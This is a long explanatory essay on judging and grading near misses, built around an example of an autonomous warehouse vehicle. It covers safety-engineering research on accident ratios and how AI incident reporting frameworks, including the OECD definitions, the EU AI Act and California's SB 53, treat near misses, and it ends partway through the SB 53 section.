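### Which rescues deserve credit

The consultancy Human Reliability distinguishes near misses that "failed safe" from those that "failed lucky". In one of its examples, someone miscalculates how much liquid to put in a tank, nobody is supervising, and the operator does not respond to the high-level alarm, but an automatic trip stops the filling. Human Reliability classes this as failing safe, along with events in which someone made an effective recovery. But the trip was the tank's last remaining safeguard, and a passer-by who thinks quickly enough to prevent one accident may not be there next time, so a grade needs a stricter test of what deserves credit.

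Chemical engineers have such a test for designing plants. In layer of protection analysis, a method for deciding whether a process has enough safeguards, a safeguard counts as an *independent protection layer* only if it meets three criteria:

- **Effective.** It can stop the sequence in time when it works as intended.
- **Independent.** It does not depend on whatever started the sequence or on another layer that the analyst has already counted.
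- **Auditable.** People can inspect, test and document it.

CCPS's examples of faults found during inspection show why engineers insist on audits, since none of these faults would have appeared on a diagram. At one plant, iron scale had completely blocked the header of an emergency vent. At another, the lining of an emergency shutdown valve had deformed and jammed it open. In a third case, workers found a rupture disc, a plate meant to burst under excess pressure, with its shipping cover still in place.

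The same criteria can be used after an event. A grade should reflect how often the same failures would lead to harm if they happened again, so the company should **credit a rescue only to the extent that it could rely on the same rescue happening again**. A successful rescue shows that the rescuer or device worked once, but not that the next failure would leave them unaffected, or that anyone has checked whether they will be there.

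In Case A, the scanner passes because it can stop the vehicle in time, it works separately from the vision model, and a technician can test it every month by putting a dummy in the aisle. If dust can blind both the scanner and the camera, the company should reduce the credit.

In Case B, the worker fails the test. She was effective only because she happened to look up. She may not be independent of the initial failure, since poor lighting could hide her from the camera and the vehicle from her. A company also can't audit her reflexes without putting her in danger.

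In Case C, the emergency-stop button is a planned safeguard that a technician can test, but the contractor was beside it by coincidence. The button does nothing unless someone within reach is watching, so the rescue as a whole gets no credit. It would get credit if the warehouse had posted a trained attendant at the button whenever the vehicle ran.

The earlier example used invented figures of 0.2 for a worker in the vehicle's path and 0.01 for a scanner failure. The stricter rule raises the worker's chance of not getting clear from 0.5 to 1, because nobody has tested that figure. In Cases B and C, the scanner did not stop the vehicle, so its factor is also 1.

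| Event | What stopped it | Credit for the rescue | Conditional probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Laser scanner | Yes | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Case B | The worker herself | No | 0.2 |
| Case C | Visiting contractor | No | 0.2 |
| Case C with a trained attendant who succeeds nine times in ten | Attendant | Yes | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |

Giving the contractor no credit barely changes the probability. If a visitor is within reach of the button 5% of the time and would press it soon enough on half of those occasions, including that chance would lower the probability only from 0.2 to 0.195. The rule matters more for the worker, where it doubles the probability, but even that is small compared with the uncertainty in the other figures.

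All three events count as near misses. Who made the rescue should affect the grade only if it affects how dependable the rescue was. An attendant from an outside security firm, on duty under a contract and regularly tested, deserves more credit than an employee who happened to walk past. The rescue also doesn't change who is responsible, so the warehouse and the manufacturer are still responsible for a vehicle that drove at someone, even though the contractor intervened.

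Cases where the likely victim prevented the harm need particular care. The Institute of Medicine encourages hospitals to involve patients in checking their own treatment and regards them as an extra, highly motivated line of defence. But it warns that hurried staff might come to rely entirely on patients, many of whom lack the information or are too ill to help. A patient's check should therefore supplement, and never replace, the hospital's own checks, and the same applies to a worker who has learned to listen for the vehicle.

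### The objection about human skill

Some safety researchers would say that this rule gives machines credit and treats people as unreliable. Their school, *Safety-II*, is associated with Erik Hollnagel. The older approach, which they call Safety-I, tries to find and prevent failures. Safety-II holds that work usually goes well because people keep adjusting to conditions that no procedure covers, and that organisations should study those adjustments as closely as they study errors.

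The objection is persuasive in hospitals. The Institute of Medicine describes health care as a low-reliability system in which the professional is often the patient's only protection from harm. Staff continually catch and deflect errors, sometimes without realizing it. An auditor would not credit much of this skill, because a nurse may know something is wrong before she can explain why. A rule that credits only documented safeguards could therefore make a ward with excellent nurses look as dangerous as one with poor nurses.

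It could also encourage managers to design people out of the system. In *Moving from a human as problem to a human as solution*, Zimmermann and Renaud (2019) found this attitude in cybersecurity, where organisations generally see people as a problem and constrain them with layers of policy. A warehouse that draws the same lesson from Case C might ban visitors from touching the emergency stop.

Some of this objection rests on a misunderstanding of the rule. The rule does not favour machines, since a trained operator who has enough time to answer an alarm and practises doing so can pass all three tests, while a camera system that nobody has tested fails. The rule also affects only the grade, so a company can rate Case C as very serious and still thank the contractor, ask what he noticed, and learn how long he had to act.

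An incident form should record how someone stopped the event as well as what failed, because an informal recovery often shows where a formal safeguard belongs. For example, if a contractor saw a vehicle only because he was standing at a corner with a clear view, that corner may be a good place for an attendant or a second sensor. Van der Schaaf's approach gives recoveries their own set of causes, with separate entries for how someone detected the problem, diagnosed it and corrected it.

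The objection is harder to answer when the skill is real but undocumented. Records could supply the evidence. If a ward finds that its nurses catch 95 of every 100 wrong syringes, it has grounds to rely on them again and can give them credit for it. But the ward would need to know about both the errors they caught and the ones they missed, and people seldom report errors they catch.

Van der Schaaf and Kanse studied how many corrected errors go unreported at a Dutch chemical plant with about 200 employees and a well-established reporting system that received around two reports a day. For 15 working days, 21 operators kept confidential diaries of occasions when they had made an error and then corrected it. They recorded 33 and said they would have reported only three of these through the plant's system.

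On average, the operators thought these errors could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents the plant normally recorded. None of them gave fear or shame as a reason for not reporting, although managers had expected fear to be one of the main reasons. The operators said that there was nothing to learn, that the reporting system was not meant for such events, or that they had fully recovered from the error and nothing remained to fix.

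The study was small and covered one shift at one plant, but it suggests that organisations undervalue skill mainly because they do not record it, whatever grading rule they use. They probably record rescues by outsiders even less often. The contractor in Case C may not know that the warehouse has a reporting form, and the worker he saved may be the only other person who knows what happened.

### Who the rescuer was

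Van Steen and colleagues have made the most developed recent attempt to classify near misses by what stopped them. Their cybersecurity typology has four categories, based on whether a person or a system stopped the event and whether they did so by acting or by not acting.

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | An analyst notices unusual network traffic and blocks the devices | An employee believes a fraudulent email but is too busy to answer it |
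| **System** | Software blocks an account that is copying too much data | An attack fails because the victim has not installed the software version it was written for |

The passive row is useful because incident forms rarely have a place to record a potential disaster that ended on its own. Van Steen and colleagues think organisations should begin with active near misses, which are easier to monitor and encourage. They warn that passive ones can hide weaknesses and create a false sense of security.

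Their two real examples of active human near misses are less convincing. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware was spreading around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the program kept contacting an unregistered internet address. He registered the address, which turned out to trigger a kill switch that halted the spread. In 2016, thieves tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank by sending fraudulent payment instructions. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" and asked for clarification, which exposed the fraud and prevented further losses of about $850–870 million.

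Both events did damage before anyone intervened. WannaCry had already disrupted hospitals and companies, and the thieves still stole tens of millions of dollars. Each event was an accident for the victims already hit and a near miss with respect to the further losses that were prevented. Calling either one only a near miss would leave out the harm, just as calling the fallen warehouse stock only an accident leaves out the danger to the worker.

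Both rescuers were also outsiders. Hutchins did not work for the organisations he protected, and the Deutsche Bank employee worked for a different bank from the one under attack. The typology does not record this, so they fall in the same cell as a security analyst whose employer pays her to watch the network. In the warehouse, Cases B and C would both be active human near misses, and only the written description would show that Case C depended on a visitor.

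The more important omission is whether the victim could rely on the same rescue again. In both of these cases, it could not. Unlike a faulty camera, attackers learn from failure, so the next ransomware may have no kill switch and the next thieves may check their spelling.

The passive human cell has the same problem. It includes both the forgotten email, which was luck, and an employee who refuses, under pressure, to skip the second signature that company policy requires for a transfer. That policy is a planned safeguard, and an auditor can check whether staff follow it. A company that uses the typology should add two fields, one for the rescuer's connection to the organisation and one for whether anyone had planned the rescue.

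### When an outsider causes the event

**Case E.** A delivery driver sticks tape over the vehicle's camera as a prank. The vision model receives a black image and detects nobody. The vehicle drives towards a worker, and the laser scanner stops it.

From a safety point of view, Case E counts as a near miss whoever applied the tape, because the vehicle kept driving with no usable picture. Mud or a loose label could block the camera just as well. A company that dismisses the case as vandalism will miss the design fault, which is that the vehicle did not stop.

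Industrial practice tends to count near misses regardless of who caused them. CCPS's list of near misses includes "Truck backed into wellhead" and a snow plough that grazed a gas line, with no condition about who was driving. API's definition of a process safety event covers an undesired event that could have led to a release under slightly different circumstances, whatever its cause. API excludes releases from transport pipelines outside the responsible company's control, as well as most truck and rail operations until the vehicle starts connecting to the plant. These limits depend on who controls the equipment, so they would not exclude an outsider's interference with a machine that the warehouse operates.

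A lawyer might see Case E differently. In common-law countries, a court hearing a negligence claim can find that a third party's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between a company's fault and an injury. This finding is more likely if the company could not reasonably have foreseen the act. If the vehicle had hit the worker, the manufacturer might have argued that the driver, not the vision model, caused the injury.

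That argument is about who should pay. It has little bearing on a near miss, which usually leaves no injury to compensate, and even less on whether the next worker is safe. Using it to decide what to log would be like leaving out a fire because an arsonist started it. The US rule that excuses device manufacturers from reporting some malfunctions caused solely by user error has a similar weakness.

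The legal view can still give the company a reason to leave events out of the log. Once the company has recorded one taped-over camera, it can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable, so a cautious legal department may prefer that nobody record the first. Van Steen and colleagues cite a proposal to protect organisations from liability when they report near misses in cybersecurity, and the same reasoning applies here.

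Case E starts with the same grade as Case A, because the grade takes the initial failure as given, whether a software fault or a strip of tape caused it. With a working scanner and no credit for the worker's reflexes, the result is again 0.002. But the cause does affect how often the company should expect the failure. Pranks may be rare in a locked warehouse and common in a yard that the public can enter.

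A deliberate cause can also raise the grade, because it weakens the assumption that safeguards fail independently. A person who covers the camera may cover the scanner too, whereas mud on the camera is little evidence that the scanner will fail. If one prankster in ten would cover both, the chance that the scanner fails to stop the vehicle is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, and the probability of a collision rises to about 0.022. That is eleven times the figure for Case A, even though the scanner worked both times. Someone who intended to hurt the worker would be even more dangerous, because he could wait until the scanner was out of service.

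A manufacturer whose vehicles work in busy public yards will record more interference than one whose vehicles stay behind locked doors, so a bare count would unfairly make its product look worse. If the cause is recorded in a separate field, analysts can leave out interference when they compare manufacturers and include it when they decide what to fix. Both the warehouse and the manufacturer need the report, because the warehouse can keep the delivery driver out of the building, but only the manufacturer can make the vehicle stop when its camera goes dark.

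## Whether near-miss records predict serious accidents

A company that logs events like Cases A to E hopes they are related to the accident it wants to prevent. Nana and colleagues, for example, expect that near misses may help the US Department of Defense find precursors that also lead to actual mishaps. This hope depends on two claims that people often confuse.

The *common cause hypothesis* holds that near misses and accidents result from the same kinds of failure, so correcting the causes of near misses should also prevent accidents. The stronger *fixed ratio* claim holds that near misses, minor injuries and serious injuries occur in constant proportions, so halving the near misses would halve the deaths. *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (Wright, 2002) argues that researchers have repeatedly tested one claim and drawn conclusions about the other.

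A fixed ratio of near misses to serious accidents does not imply that they share causes, or vice versa. Suppose that every year, warehouse staff trip over loose packaging 50 times for every time a vehicle hits someone. Tidying the floor would still not prevent any collisions. The same camera fault might injure someone once in 20 failures in a crowded aisle but once in 2,000 at night, so the ratio can vary a hundredfold even when the cause is the same. Wright makes a similar point about level crossings, where the harm in a collision depends on the train's speed and weight and the number of passengers, but none of these explains why a car was on the track.

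### The accident triangles

The best-known ratio comes from H. W. Heinrich, who had worked in the American insurance industry. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

Frank Bird expanded the triangle in 1969, according to SafetyCulture's *The Safety Triangle* (2024). Wright reports that Bird analysed 1,753,498 accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious or disabling injury, Bird reported 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 incidents with no visible damage. A later triangle by Skiba, based on West German records, had about 70,000 near accidents for each death.

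These figures are hard to compare because the category at the top of the triangle differs between them. Heinrich counted an injury as "major" if anyone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that this includes almost any injury needing more than first aid. He describes a safety director who thought his company's one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed Heinrich's ratio, although all 31 were major under Heinrich's definition.

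Manuele also doubts that the data existed. Nobody has found Heinrich's records, and Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition, worked only from the earlier editions. Heinrich changed his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, in the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. The fourth edition, in 1959, added that the ratio came from a study of over 5,000 cases. At that ratio, more than 4,500 of the cases would have to be accidents that hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such events.

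The ratio cannot apply to every type of accident either. Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. On Heinrich's figures, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping without injury.

If the ratio of minor to serious injuries were fixed, both would fall at the same rate. Manuele cites US workers' compensation data for 1999 to 2003 in which the number of claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as the number worth less than $2,000, and the number above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. The gap is smaller in older national figures from the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, in which the overall injury rate fell by 80% over 40 years and the rate of deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by 67%. Petersen took these older figures as evidence against a common cause, but Wright replies that they don't show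 anything about causes and, if anything, suggest that frequency and severity are related. Both sets of figures count against a fixed ratio, but a company could still prevent some deaths by preventing minor accidents.

### Comparing the causes

Heinrich had some evidence on causes as well as ratios. He assigned a single cause to each of 50,000 accidents and found a similar mix of causes whether the accident caused a major injury, a minor injury or none. However, he seems to have classified them all himself, and nobody checked whether a second person would have assigned the same causes.

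Wright tested the hypothesis with 240 incidents at one British railway company. Someone was injured or killed in 17 of them, 25 caused only damage, and 198 were near misses. The reports came from formal inquiries, shorter investigations of trains that had passed a red signal, and a confidential reporting scheme for staff. Wright sorted the causes into 21 types, such as lapses of attention, poor training and badly designed equipment, and an incident could have several.

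The injury accidents had an average of 4.6 causes each and the near misses 2.9, but the difference might only reflect that investigators look harder when someone has died. She therefore compared each cause's share of all the causes assigned at that level of harm, instead of comparing counts.

For 18 of the 21 causes, Wright found no significant difference between the levels. The exceptions were training, procedures and "knowledge-based" errors, which people make when they reason through an unfamiliar problem. All three made up a larger share of causes in injury accidents than in near misses. Wright concluded that the results gave qualified support to the common cause hypothesis.

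This result needs qualifying because, with only 17 injury accidents, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Wright also used a strict threshold for significance, which was sound practice because she was making many comparisons. At the usual 5% level, she would also have found differences in rule violations and in two of the four broad groups into which she sorted the causes. On the other hand, the differences in training and procedures may partly reflect how people investigated, since a long inquiry is more likely to uncover such background causes. Staff had also chosen to report some of the near misses, and these may not be typical.

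A later Dutch study, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), compared accidents and near misses involving trains that had passed signals at danger, and also found the same patterns of causes in both. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) restates the hypothesis in terms of networks of factors. This version is harder to satisfy, because two events can have the same list of causes but differ in how those causes affected each other.

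### Predicting deaths at US mines

A site with more near misses is not necessarily more likely to have a death, even if near misses and accidents share causes. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether the number of reportable events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. These are dangerous events that US mines must report even if nobody is hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions of gas or dust, and failures of hoisting equipment. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

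The table gives their results as *odds ratios*. A ratio of 1.08 means that each additional event multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 1.08. Deaths were rare, so this is close to an 8% rise in probability.

| Event in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
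| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent predictive power of near misses disappears in the last column. A mine with 1,000 workers has more near misses and more deaths than a mine with ten, so the raw counts partly reflect size. The remaining predictive power is small but statistically significant.

Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio. With their first set of categories, lost-time injuries were a weaker predictor than injuries with no lost time, the reverse of what the triangle implies. When they grouped mines by total days lost, the results fit the triangle. Whether the records support the triangle can therefore depend on how an analyst groups them. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), which also used the government's mine records, likewise concluded, with caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths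 the following year.

The near misses may have predicted deaths because they were unusually dangerous. About 75% of the 22,140 events without injury were rock falls from the mine's roof or working face, which Yorio and Moore note could easily have killed someone. Mines that went on to have a death had reported 1.21 such events per 200,000 hours worked in the previous year, almost seven times the rate of 0.18 at other mines. Their rate of lost-time injuries was only about twice as high.

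A high count of roof falls may partly identify mines that are underground rather than mines that are badly run. Nearly half the mines were sand and gravel operations, which seldom have a roof that could fall, and the models adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Yorio and Moore's results are good evidence that reports of dangerous near misses can help a regulator decide where to look, but weaker evidence that a given mine would prevent deaths by reducing its count.

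### Most minor events could not have killed anyone

Few companies restrict their near-miss reports to events as dangerous as roof falls. In the British railway scheme that Wright helped to develop, the people reporting an incident also rated what it could have led to. They thought about a third could have killed someone. Wright suspects even this was too high, because some people wanted their report taken seriously and others imagined every possible failure happening at once.

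The mismatch is clearer for minor injuries. Wright cites unpublished work by the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who found that almost all the lost-time injuries at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs, which had little to do with the plant's main danger, a release of chemicals. A 1993 analysis by Tinline and a colleague found little or no correlation between lost-time injuries and loss of containment at chemical plants.

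National statistics also show that the causes of common injuries often differ from the causes of deadly ones. In figures quoted from the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, handling materials accounted for 25% of temporary total disabilities but only 6% of deaths and permanent total disabilities. Electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary ones.

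Hale proposed a separate accident triangle for each type of accident. Vehicles that nearly hit people would belong to one triangle and trips over packaging to another. Only near misses that could have become serious would probably share causes with serious accidents. Manuele similarly accepts that frequent events may predict severe ones if a high-energy source is present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contact.

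This is a strong reason to grade near misses by potential severity, as Hallowell's method and Event Risk Classification do, instead of adding them up. Suppose the warehouse records 450 trips and scrapes in a year and 50 occasions when a vehicle drove at someone. The next year, trips and scrapes halve to 225, but the vehicle events double to 100. The total falls 35%, from 500 to 325, even though the danger of a death has probably doubled.

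Wright describes a problem with grading by potential severity. On British railways, the potential severity assigned to a train passing a red signal depended mainly on where it happened. If the track layout kept other trains out of the way, the event was recorded as having no potential for harm, even though the driver might have missed a signal at a busy junction for the same reason. As with the empty aisle in Case D, the grade should reflect normal operation and not just the place where the failure occurred.

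### Would another person classify the event the same way?

Trends in a near-miss log are meaningful only if different people classify the same event in roughly the same way. Otherwise, the number of recorded near misses can change when a new analyst takes over, even if safety has not changed.

Wright tested this for causes. Two experienced analysts independently classified 14 incidents. They agreed on 29 causes and differed on 8, so their agreement was 29 out of 37, or 78.4%. This simple percentage does not allow for matches that happen by chance. A common measure that does is *Cohen's kappa*:

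κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Wright's table of results contains enough detail to estimate kappa. With 21 possible causes for each of 14 incidents, each analyst made 294 yes-or-no decisions. Both said yes to 29, they disagreed on 8, and both said no to the other 257. They therefore agreed on about 97% of decisions. That figure is flattering, because most causes do not apply to most incidents. Two people who assigned causes at random, but as often as these analysts did, would agree about 80% of the time. Kappa is then:

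(0.973 − 0.801) / (1 − 0.801) ≈ 0.86

Some causes, such as lapses of attention, were far more common than others. Allowing for this lowers the estimate only to about 0.83, which is still high. But the trial was small, and both analysts already knew the scheme well. Supervisors who fill in a form a few times a year would probably agree less.

People who agree about an event's causes may still disagree about its seriousness. The administrators of the same railway scheme had a scale for rating severity and frequency, but Wright reports that it was unreliable and that ratings depended on who was using it. This is a problem because the evidence suggests companies should record potential severity. A company could reduce the problem by asking for facts that two people can check, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the worker, and working out the grade from those. It should also have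 a second person grade a sample of events without seeing the first person's answers, and calculate kappa for the grades.

### When the number of reports rises

Suppose the warehouse receives twice as many near-miss reports as it did last year. The vehicles may have become more dangerous, staff may be reporting a larger share of what they see, or the vehicles may simply be running more. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

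Reports = exposure × near misses per unit of exposure × share of near misses that people report

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) applies this reasoning to counts of harm from AI. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without a denominator, meaning the number of opportunities for harm.

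In the following invented example, reports double while the vehicles' running hours triple.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 80 |
| Hours of vehicle operation | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 hours | 4.0 | 2.7 |

The rate has fallen by a third. A manager who looked only at the count would think safety had got worse.

The manager could also be wrong to celebrate. Suppose staff reported half of all near misses last year but only a quarter this year because they had grown tired of the form. The true number of near misses would then have risen from 80 to 320, and the true rate would have risen by a third, from 8 to about 10.7 per 1,000 hours, even though the reported rate fell by a third. If a training campaign had instead raised the share reported this year to three-quarters, the true rate would have fallen by more than half, to about 3.6.

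People may report only a very small share of near misses, as van der Schaaf and Kanse's diary study suggests. Reports are also not a random sample, since people are more likely to remember and report a dramatic escape than a fault in an empty aisle. Comparing reports with an automatic record is one way to estimate the share. If the vehicles logged 200 scanner stops that followed a vision failure, and staff reported 20 of them, the share for that type of event is 10%. An increase in reports without an increase in logged stops would then suggest better reporting rather than more danger.

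Near-miss rates can also be calculated per hour of operation or per encounter with a person. Hours are easy to record, but a vehicle that spends an hour in an empty aisle cannot hit anyone there. Near misses per encounter are a better measure of how well the vision model works. If the company moves its vehicles to a busier building, near misses per encounter may stay the same while near misses per hour double. The people in the building are then in more danger even though the software is no worse, so the company needs both rates.

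Santoro thinks driverless vehicles are the one area of AI that largely avoids this problem, because regulators can obtain the miles driven as well as the crashes. For AI in hospitals, he compares three possible denominators: every output of the model, every recommendation a clinician responds to, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, many of which no clinician ever sees. Twenty near misses among 1,000 patient encounters would be a rate of 2%, but if each encounter involved 200 outputs, the rate per output would be only 0.01%. A developer that publishes the rate per output without naming the denominator could make its product look 200 times safer than a competitor's that has the same record but is reported per encounter.

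## How AI laws and frameworks treat near misses

A law or framework may already define which events a company that builds or uses AI systems must report, so the company cannot always choose its own definition of a near miss. Most voluntary frameworks and public databases for AI include near misses, but most laws require a report only after serious harm. The texts also differ on how likely the harm must have been and whether it matters that an outsider caused the event.

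### The OECD's incidents and hazards

Several later frameworks borrow their definitions from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper draws on more than 30 existing standards and laws and sorts events by whether harm occurred. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health or legal rights, to critical infrastructure, or to the environment, property or communities. The term *AI hazard* covers events and circumstances that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

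The OECD classifies near misses as AI hazards. This is confusing for anyone used to safety engineering, where a hazard is a dangerous condition, because the OECD's term also covers events. For example, an unplugged laser scanner is an AI hazard if it leaves people exposed to a faulty vision model, and so is a vehicle narrowly missing a worker. A count of AI hazards would therefore mix dangerous conditions with near misses unless its compiler separated them.

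On its own, the definition fits near misses badly because it covers events that could still lead to an incident. In Case B, the event can no longer lead to a collision once the worker has jumped clear. Perset and Aranda address this in a note, where they write that near misses "could have led" to an incident and are therefore hazards.

"Plausibly" has no numerical threshold, but it sets a lower bar than aviation's "high probability of an accident". A 1% chance that a vehicle would hit someone is plausible without being high. The OECD does grade hazards by what they could have caused. A *serious AI hazard* is one that could plausibly lead to a death, serious harm to health or another grave outcome, so Case B qualifies even though the worker was unhurt. The definitions don't prevent one event from being both an incident and a hazard. If a vehicle bruises a worker's foot, that is an AI incident,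 and the same event may also be a serious AI hazard because the vehicle could have killed her.

An event can fall within the OECD's categories even if its cause lies outside the AI system. "Use" includes intentional and unintentional misuse and uses the developer never intended, and harm can also arise when two AI systems interact. In Case E, the delivery driver who taped over the camera was hardly using the vehicle, but a vehicle that keeps driving without a camera image is arguably malfunctioning, and a malfunction is enough for the event to qualify.

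### Databases and research frameworks

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, puts harm and near harm in one category. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces the database's definition to a 2021 paper by Sean McGregor, who included situations in which an AI system "very nearly" caused real-world harm. The current definition covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". "Near" suggests a test of closeness, but again the definition gives no figure. "Alleged" means that nobody has to prove the harm first, and "implicated" is weaker than "caused", so an event can qualify even if a person was mainly to blame.

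A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that could have caused harm but requires that the event "becomes public". Under that definition, Case B is not an incident if the warehouse keeps quiet about it. The AI Incident Database has no such condition, but someone still has to submit a report. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society rather than companies or governments. A vehicle that narrowly misses a worker probably won't make the news the way a fatal collision would. A shortage of near misses in these databases is therefore poor evidence that near misses are rare.

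In 2025, Dixon and Frase, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposed standard components for a mandatory reporting form. Sidhu and colleagues summarise these as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. Dixon and Frase build on the OECD's definition but use "AI incident" for near misses too, so the term means different things in the two frameworks.

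A form with these components would need a separate field for potential severity to record near misses properly. If a supervisor fills in "severity of harm" for Case B, the literal answer is "none", and the record looks trivial. An older CSET framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, but Case B fits neither category well because that particular collision did not happen and never will.

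Wei and Heim make the clearest distinctions. They divide the development of an incident into four levels, which in the warehouse would be:

1. **Hazard.** The vision model cannot recognise people who are crouching.
2. **Situation.** The company installs the model in a vehicle that shares its aisles with people who sometimes crouch.
3. **Near miss.** The vehicle drives at a crouching worker, who rolls out of the way.
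4. **Harm event.** The vehicle hits her.

Wei and Heim call the first two levels "issues" and the last two "incidents". Their scheme matches the ordinary safety meaning of "hazard" much better than the OECD's usage does, and it separates the outdated document in a binder from the escaping air. But it has no test of likelihood, so any event that could have led to harm and did not is a near miss. Wei and Heim say they do not claim their definition is ready for practical use. They also exclude attacks in which an outsider compromises an AI system, which they treat as security incidents. Case E would be hard to classify under this exclusion, because taping over a camera is a deliberate attack that needs no computer skills.

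### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires harm. Under Article 3(49), a *serious incident* occurs when an incident with an AI system, or a malfunction in one, brings about any of four outcomes, even indirectly:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
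- serious harm to property or the environment

The AI Act uses "serious incident" to mean something closer to an accident, whereas in aviation the term means an event that nearly became one. This difference is likely to cause some confusion when a robotics company hires a safety manager from an airline.

The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents. High-risk is a legal category for systems that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for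 a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

In Article 73, "reasonable likelihood" refers to whether the AI system caused the harm, not whether harm could have occurred. If a worker dies under a vehicle and nobody yet knows whether the software was at fault, the provider must report the death when a link seems reasonably likely. If the vehicle misses the worker by a centimetre, the article does not require a report, even if the software was certainly at fault.

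The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 confirms this reading. It counts a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, so a vision model that misses a worker has malfunctioned. But the malfunction must also have caused, or be likely to have caused, one of the serious harms. The Commission's announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), lists early detection of risks as one aim of the reporting duty. A rule that takes effect only after a death or serious injury is too late to protect the first victim, though it can help protect others.

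The Act is less strict about causation, since an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the example of an AI system that produces an incorrect medical analysis. The patient is harmed only after a clinician acts on the analysis, but the provider must still report the incident.

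But if the same system makes the same mistake and the clinician notices, the patient is safe and nobody has to report anything. The provider's duty to report depends on how alert a hospital's staff were that day, although a lucky catch makes the system no safer. The staff who catch the most errors would also generate the fewest reports about the system that makes them.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes a single system causes each incident. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without anyone arranging it. A physical equivalent would be two warehouse vehicles from different manufacturers that each swerve to avoid the other and pin a worker between them. Each provider could say that its vehicle behaved as designed.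 Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to state that interactions between systems can cause unexpected behaviour. Their proposal would settle who has to report a serious injury, but it would not change the treatment of near misses.

None of these duties has taken effect yet for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission took comments on its guidance until 7 November 2025, and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026.

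Article 55 separately requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, to notify the Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents. Latham & Watkins note that the EU's Code of Practice for such models contains provisions on how to meet this duty, and that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address it. The commitment in the Code therefore also concerns serious incidents. The Act defines these by their outcome, so a near miss does not trigger the duty in Article 55, however severe the harm it could have caused. The Commission can still look into events on its own initiative. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

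### California's exception for deception

California's SB 53 covers developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Sidhu and colleagues quote the four kinds of event that qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
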